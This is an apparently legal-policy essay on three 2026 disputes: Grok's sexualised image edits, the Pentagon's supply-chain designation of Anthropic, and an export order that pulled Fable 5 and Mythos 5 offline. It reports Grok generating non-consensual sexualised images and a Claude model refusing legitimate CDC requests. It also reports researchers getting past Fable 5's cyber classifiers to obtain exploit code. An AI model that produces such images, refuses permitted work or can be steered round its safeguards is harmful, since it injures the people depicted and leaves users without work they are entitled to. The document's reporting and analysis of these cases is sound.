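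Timing is the most likely explanation. X had announced its better-targeted limit twelve days earlier, and far fewer of the images were appearing on its public pages, so it was harder to argue that the matter was urgent. An interim order would have helped most in the first week of January. The Commission could have had the power to issue one by then if it had opened proceedings as soon as its officials were calling the images illegal. By late January, most of what remained was on Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics says the DSA did not cover.

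Britain had a similar gap. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court for an interim or full order that requires payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026) explains that such orders are for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and that the court must find them appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. But the Act exempts some chatbots, which Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) describes as those that let people talk only to the chatbot, don't search multiple websites or databases for answers and can't generate pornography. Ofcom said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service.

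### One feature or the whole service

AI Forensics checked whether the limits worked on X. Around half of the Grok images in its sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. The drop is good evidence that something had changed, but the rule of 14 January can't explain all of it, because X announced that rule in the evening. Either X had brought in the safeguard before announcing it, or the craze was fading, or paying users asked for different pictures. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned reports the next day that the new rule was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still producing leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

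The limits worked badly outside the public account. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures of people who, they told it, had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and in 29 of 43 in a second, according to counts relayed by Malwarebytes, a security company. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, which shows that refusal was technically feasible. The test doesn't show how often real users made such requests, because the reporters chose their scenarios to resemble abuse.

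The narrow measure therefore did much to stop Grok publishing these images on X, but much less to stop people making them. The harms differ because a picture under a woman's own post reaches everyone who follows her, whereas one kept on a man's phone humiliates nobody until he shows it to someone. But he can still post that picture anywhere, and a sexualised image of a child is abuse material even if it is never shared.

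A national block on Grok stopped people who obeyed it from making private images, which X's limits did not cover. It gave residents who feared appearing in the images less protection than it seems. A user in another country could still alter a Malaysian woman's photo, and her friends in Kuala Lumpur could still see the result because X stayed open in both countries. X's limit on the Grok account applied everywhere, so it also protected her from users abroad.

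A full block also cut off everyone who used Grok for something else. A student in Jakarta who used it to check her chemistry homework lost access for three weeks because of what other people did with photographs. Bouchaud had an AI model sort the posts that tagged Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for an image, so up to three quarters were questions or other requests, even in the week when the craze began. Those posts were on X and mostly in English, so the proportions may have been different among Indonesian and Malaysian users of the app.

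In the invented payment-service example, near-certainty about the danger favoured the broad measure because it prevented more harm. Whether the same was true for Grok depends on which harm the government wanted to prevent. Limiting one feature was the better way to stop humiliating pictures from spreading on X, because it prevented more harm and caused less. A full block could do more against private images until xAI blocked requests for them on its own service.

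But governments could not impose the narrow measure themselves. An internet provider can block a website, but only xAI could switch off one kind of edit. A government that wants the feature gone has to persuade the company, and a block is one way to do it. X announced its better limit three days after Malaysia's block, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and on the day California opened its own, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Britain did not block Grok and got the same limit on X as Indonesia, which did.

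Apple and Google could also have removed Grok from their app stores, which would have been a broad measure too. Engadget reported that neither had done so, although their policies prohibit such apps and they had removed similar ones from smaller developers.

### The censorship objection

Musk wrote on X that British ministers wanted any excuse for censorship. The White House, including Vice President JD Vance, had already called an EU fine against X an attack on free speech. That fine, of 120 million euros in December 2025, concerned X's blue verification badges, not Grok. By the time Vergnolle wrote, US officials were pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less.

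European officials replied that the images were unlawful in themselves. NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* quoted a Commission spokesman as saying "This is not spicy. This is illegal," referring to Grok's "spicy mode" for adult content. Ofcom pointed out that it doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove, only whether their precautions are adequate.

The reply is right about sexualised images of children, and about intimate images of adults in countries that prohibit making or sharing them without consent. Nobody needs to weigh the value of such images to public debate. But the reply doesn't cover everything the estimates counted, since an image of an invented adult in swimwear is lawful in most of Europe. It also doesn't justify blocking Grok's answers to written questions, which were lawful. The censorship objection is weak against X's limit of 14 January but has some force against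 the national blocks, which also blocked a lot of lawful speech.

It also has some force against the Commission's demand that the images disappear completely. AI Forensics, a critic of xAI, accepts that nobody can eliminate every harmful output from a generative AI system. An authority that refuses to lift a restriction until a company does so can keep the restriction in place indefinitely. It would be fairer to ask the company to refuse harmful requests as reliably as its competitors already do.

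The authorities' later conduct counts against Musk's accusation, which is in effect one of pretext. Malaysia and Indonesia restored Grok after X offered safeguards, even though Reuters was still getting it to produce sexualised images around that time. A government looking for an excuse to keep blocking Grok could have cited those results. Ofcom never asked a court to block X. If anything, the authorities were too easily satisfied and could have tested the safeguards before relying on X's word.

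### The investigations since

In October 2026 Ofcom said that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties. It had not yet issued a provisional view, and X would have the right to respond to one before any final decision. If Ofcom found a breach, it could fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. During the investigation Ofcom had also found pornography on X that users could see without proving their age, and X had fixed this.

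Ofcom had also obtained changes to the standalone service, although it had no power over it. According to Ofcom, xAI, by now called SpaceXAI, had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing in January, though the Reuters results suggest that some still got through. The company later stopped people in the UK from generating or viewing pornographic images on Grok. These changes depend on the company's cooperation.

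The Commission's case was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If she is right, X failed to test the feature before releasing it, which was the step that would have hurt innocent users least. X could face a fine of up to 6% of its turnover.

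The dispute over the blue badges has moved faster. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's proposed fixes on 15 July. X has challenged the fine in court, claiming among other things that the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence and denied X full access to the file (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A ruling on those points would also affect how the Commission must run the Grok case.

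In the United States, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent such images, according to Android Headlines. Vergnolle also cites allegations in US courts that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and left out standard safeguards, and a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing its existing ones. The ban does make the law clearer, because an authority no longer has to argue about whether a platform assessed its risks properly.

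## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, excluding it from the Pentagon's work. The Pentagon was acting on a prediction about what the company might do to its own product, whereas anyone with an X account could see what Grok was doing two months earlier. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation and found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

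### The contract dispute

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side disputed. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

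Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. At first, the Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

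That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. From December he exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

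The argument was also public. In January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use, and Amodei published an essay warning about AI abuses within democracies. When they met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

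At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

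Agencies began to comply the same day. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

### Two statutes

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier because someone might tamper with what it supplies. Congress passed the older of the two laws out of concern that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the newer one differs.

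| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation passed after a Senate report of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
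| What Hegseth found | Exclusion was necessary, and no less intrusive measure was reasonably available | The same, and an urgent national security interest required immediate action |
| Effect on Anthropic | It could not supply national security systems, even as a subcontractor | The Pentagon removes its products, and contractors may not use them in Pentagon work |
| Outcome | Judge Lin set it aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

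The posts of 27 February went much further than either designation. Under Hegseth's post, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to run its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this ban and did not defend it in court. It argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he lacked the power to order it. Judge Lin answered that contractors had to take Hegseth at his word, because the Pentagon could quietly stop hiring those who didn't.

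Many of the people affected had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. One of its partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with warfare. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

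### What officials did while they feared sabotage

Judge Lin first had to decide whether the stated fear was a pretext for retaliation. Under the First Amendment, a company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can then win by showing that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have. If an official had two motives, the government wins if the proper one alone would have led him to the same decision, even if the improper one was stronger. The Strasbourg court instead looks for the predominant purpose.

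Anthropic proved its part of the case largely with officials' own written statements. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in a post, and Michael, in a memorandum, listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. To assess the government's part, the judge compared the fear officials stated with how they had behaved.

| Date | What officials did | Why it fitted badly with a fear of sabotage |
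|---|---|---|
| 2024 to February 2026 | Cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude, with both limits in force | Nobody recorded a supply chain concern |
| 24 February | Threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | That power is for suppliers who are essential to national security |
| 27 February | Announced the designation on social media | The only analysis of the risk came one business day later |
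| 4 March | Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract | Two days earlier he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat |
| 17 to 24 March | Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then left this out of his next declaration | So grave a risk should have been central to the case throughout |
| From April | The White House discussed collaborating on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and some agencies reportedly began using it | Nobody explained why the government would work with a suspected saboteur |

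Some of this evidence has an innocent explanation. Officials can value a product and still distrust its maker, so the threat to compel supply doesn't prove that the fear was false. The talks about Mythos involved other officials, and relations later worsened when an export-control order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. The email of 4 March is harder to explain. The government's lawyers argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if the dispute had been about speech. But they also told the judge that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. A signed contract would not have removed that fear, so Michael would have had no reason to be pleased that one was close. If signing would have resolved the Pentagon's concern, then the problem was the two limits, and the Pentagon could have solved it by buying from someone else.

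Judge Lin concluded that the government had been negotiating privately for a contract while publicly making an example of a company that had criticised it. She accepted that the government might well have made a deal after the public punishment, and thought this supported the finding of retaliation.

The paperwork also had gaps. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating against Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, though nobody had amended the rules. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Congress had thus made something close to the third of Lord Sumption's proportionality questions a condition of using the power. Hegseth asserted that there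 were no such measures, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any, and his letters to Congress left out the required discussion. One alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

The judge also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. The statute covers covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation. A saboteur would have more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet.

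The government also argued, in response to the free speech claim, that it had acted as a customer. Courts give public bodies more freedom to react to the speech of their employees and contractors than to that of the general public. Judge Lin held that this latitude did not apply because Hegseth had gone beyond ending the government's own purchases and had ordered other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. When she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unlawful, he would not answer yes or no.

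### What a prior hearing would have caught

On due process, Judge Lin applied the three-part Mathews balance, beginning with Anthropic's interest. American courts hold that damage to reputation calls for a hearing only if the government also takes away a legal right or status, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court protected people whom officials had publicly listed as excessive drinkers, because the listing also barred others from selling them alcohol. The government had labelled Anthropic a national security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then the judge had suspended the measures with a preliminary injunction of 26 March.

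The second factor, the risk of error and the value of another safeguard, was the most damaging to the government. Michael's main claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could do neither. A Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic has no access to it. Anthropic can't send it small updates, as companies do with ordinary software, and has to train a new model instead. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

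A prior hearing could have been simple. Michael could have sent Anthropic his four pages on Monday and asked for a written reply. Anthropic would have explained how the Pentagon installs and tests its models, and Pentagon staff who do that work could have confirmed it. The claim about interference during an operation would then have been dropped, leaving the narrower worry that a future model might contain a hidden flaw that tests would miss. Instead, Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Michael repeated the interference claim in a declaration on 17 March and had abandoned it by 24 March.

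Hegseth might have signed the designation anyway. The government argued that its procedural errors were harmless, and its lawyers wrote that he was undoubtedly committed to his course of action. Judge Lin refused to presume that better information would have made no difference. Even if Hegseth had still signed, a hearing would have forced him to defend the designation on the narrower worry, and the courts would not have spent months on a danger that didn't exist.

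The last factor was the government's interest in acting without notice. Judge Lin accepted that real urgency about national security can outweigh almost anything, but she found none here. Anthropic couldn't interfere with the models already in use, and a future model could do no harm until the Pentagon chose to install it. Secrecy didn't prevent notice either, since the government filed its whole record on the court's public docket. The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that taking a week to hear from Anthropic first would have done little harm.

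The government argued that later review was enough because Anthropic had thirty days to request reconsideration and could go to court. But the offer of reconsideration covered only the formal designation. The President's and Hegseth's posts gave Anthropic no way to ask the agencies to reconsider.

### When notice may come afterwards

Judge Lin relied on four earlier cases to distinguish when the government must give notice before it acts from when it may do so afterwards. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a freeze on an organisation's assets over suspected links to terrorism. On her reading, the government may freeze assets first and give notice later if a warning would let the money disappear, which lawyers call asset flight. Anthropic had nothing comparable to move,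 and a warning would not have given it access to any model on a Pentagon computer.

The other three cases come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Two involve groups that the State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI, decided in 2001) and the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI, 2010). Before listing such a group, the government must notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. To delay notice, the government must show a particular need, such as harm to security or foreign policy from an earlier warning, and not just appeal to national security in general. In the NCRI case, the judges found that the State Department had violated due process even though it had followed its statute.

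On 18 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Judge Lin ruled nine days later and saw no principled reason to treat § 3252 differently. She accepted that officials can often use § 3252 lawfully without prior notice, because most of its expected targets are foreign actors who lack due process rights or hostile parties who don't depend on federal contracts. Anthropic, however, was an American company that did substantial business with the federal government.

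In all three cases, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back for a proper procedure but left the label in place in the meantime. A party can therefore prove that it deserved a hearing and still remain contained until it gets one. Judge Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation outright because she had found it wrong in substance as well as in procedure. She added that the government had not shown any harm from her injunction, which had been in force for five months.

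### The government's case

The Pentagon had more reason to worry about relying on Anthropic than its memorandum showed. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody suspected malice, but the episode shows that a developer's restrictions can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work.

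A customer can't check an AI model as it would check a rifle, because tests show only how the model behaves in the cases tried. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the two limits were essential to its founding purpose, so the Pentagon might reasonably wonder whether the company would one day train them into the model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a lawyer who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer agreed, however, that national security must not end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

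Judge Lin answered that every AI model is opaque, as the government conceded, so opacity can't explain why the government singled out Anthropic. This is only partly convincing, because a buyer depends more on the maker when a product is harder to inspect, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns.

The government also relied on judicial deference, since predicting military risk is the Pentagon's job and a judge who gets a prediction wrong is not responsible for the soldiers. At the May hearing in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and a lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the decision rule, h is very large because a model that fails in combat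 may get people killed, so even a small p, if based on evidence, could justify action.

These arguments strongly support the Pentagon's freedom to stop using Claude. Judge Lin's orders left that freedom intact and let the Pentagon change suppliers by lawful means. The arguments give much weaker support to an order that reached the Food and Drug Administration's contractor. The government gave one reason why cancelling its own contract would not be enough: Claude could still reach the Pentagon inside a subcontractor's product. This is a real problem, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum, and the ordinary rules for excluding contractors already limit subcontracts.

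### The second designation

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to win in two courts. The California case did not cover the designation under § 4713, which went to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges, Katsas, Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson, refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. That balance leaves out the contractors and their customers, and the effect on other companies that might want to criticise the Pentagon. The judges did recognise that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, and they expedited the case.

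The Pentagon's internal review was slow for a measure it had called urgent. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic reported receiving the decision on reconsideration on 4 June, three months after the designation, which stayed in force.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case but were applying a different statute. That statute, Section 4713, refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that a person can manipulate something without a bad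 motive. They counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, while saying that they had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could control Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

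There is a good argument for reading the statute this way. A soldier whose software refuses an order is in the same danger whether the developer acted from malice or conscience, and motives are hard to prove. But on this reading, almost every AI developer meets the definition. Grok's rivals, for instance, presumably refused Reuters' test requests because their developers had trained them to. A definition that broad doesn't help a court tell a real risk from a company the Secretary dislikes. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work, so the statute would limit him only if courts examined those findings closely.

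Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

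The difference between the statutes explains why the two courts could disagree about what a supply chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution. Hegseth had signed both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, yet the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Its due process ruling is hard to reconcile with what it had required for Hesai five weeks earlier. Hegseth's formal finding of urgency under § 4713 may not be enough to distinguish the cases, because a finding needs facts to support it and the government had withdrawn the most urgent fact it had claimed.

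### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument they could adopt.

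The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on the dispute. The government appealed the preliminary injunction there on 2 April, and both sides then asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. By October, Judge Lin had made her injunction permanent and nothing further had happened in the California case, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

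The two rulings leave a narrower restriction than the one announced in February. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the agencies she found to have acted unlawfully from carrying out the President's order, and it blocks Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. The remaining restriction is fairly close to what the Pentagon's worry about relying on Claude could justify. The Pentagon could have achieved the same result in February by changing suppliers, without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

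## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Pentagon's blacklisting in March had cost the company government business but left the public free to use Claude. The June order took a consumer product off the market three days after its launch. Commerce lifted the order eighteen days later, after private talks with the company.

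### From launch to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, the company had announced a predecessor, also called Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic let only selected companies use it, to repair their own systems. On 9 June, it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of these companies and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5's main extra safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

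Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

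On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How an order about foreigners cut off everyone

In American export law, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa counts as one. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify which users were foreign nationals in real time. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so the only safe way to comply was to disable both models for everyone.

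The Italian order against ChatGPT had also done more in practice than its text required. In the decision rule, c has to include the actual effects of compliance. If Commerce officials had asked Anthropic how it would comply, they would have learned those effects in an afternoon. A longer deadline would have let the company build a nationality check, but millions of people would then have had to show a passport to use a chatbot. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

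The order hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Allied governments lost access to Mythos, which they had been using to find weaknesses in their critical systems. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they might include researchers needed to fix the problem. A week before the order, the White House had issued a memorandum insisting that no company be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on, yet the order made a company cut off America's allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation could be "unplugged overnight" if it relied on others for its technology.

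### The "is informed" letter

Export controls usually work through published rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the goods, technologies and destinations that require a licence. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before issuing a broader public rule.

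Warning Anthropic in advance would not have given anyone else a copy of Fable 5, because the model was running on servers the company controlled. Speed and secrecy make more sense for chips, since a seller who hears that a rule is coming can ship large numbers of processors before officials finish consulting on it, and nobody will get them back.

The letter takes effect at once because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and follow set procedures for hearings.

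BIS also doesn't need other departments' approval to issue an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. Commerce alone therefore decided that every foreign user needed a licence, although all four departments could have had a say in whether a particular user got one.

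Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out Lutnick's two legal grounds. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. The law firm thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave a factual basis for that concern, but it knew of no precedent for using this ground to restrict all foreigners regardless of country. The second is a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said this section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

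### Whether using a model is an export

Even if BIS can control an AI model, its export controls apply only if someone exports it. The law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Giving a foreign employee a copy of Fable 5's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would probably qualify. But a customer never receives the weights. She types a question, and a computer operated by or for Anthropic runs the model and sends back an answer.

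BIS had long held that this kind of remote use is not an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that access to cloud software doesn't count as an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website. A 2016 BIS rule added that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use and would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

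Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so access can give away some of a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to working back from a finished program to its source code, which a skilled person can sometimes do. The regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. The comparison isn't exact, since distillation may be more practical. But distillation takes large numbers of queries, so it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, not a ban that stops a Canadian lawyer from using the model to check a contract.

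Rozenshtein suggested instead that code for a cyberattack might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory is stronger because the user does receive the code. But it doesn't cover most of what Fable 5 writes, so it supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to stop the attack code. The legal argument then depends on how serious Amazon's discovery was.

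### What a court could review

The 2018 Act also excludes the part of the Administrative Procedure Act under which courts normally review federal agencies. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, a Chinese company challenged its place on a list of firms restricted from receiving American exports. Notice & Comment (2022), a blog on administrative law, explains that the company brought a non-statutory claim, which argues that officials exceeded their legal powers. The D.C. Circuit (2022) heard the claim but refused to suspend the listing. Such claims are hard to win because the challenger must show that officials plainly exceeded their authority, not just that they weighed the evidence badly. Constitutional claims can probably still be brought too, since American courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring them.

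A challenger may also never see the evidence, because under BIS's *Judicial review of agency action* the government may give classified material to the judge privately. Moloney (2025) had already criticized BIS's listings of foreign parties, which often lacked transparency, dragged on and faced limited review in court. The Anthropic letter applied the same statute against an American company and its customers.

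One of those customers was Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, which had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its argument that the order went beyond the 2018 Act. *Changji Esquel* leaves this kind of claim open, and BIS's own opinions on cloud access make it credible. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion was asking the court to undo.

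### A grave flaw or a narrow one

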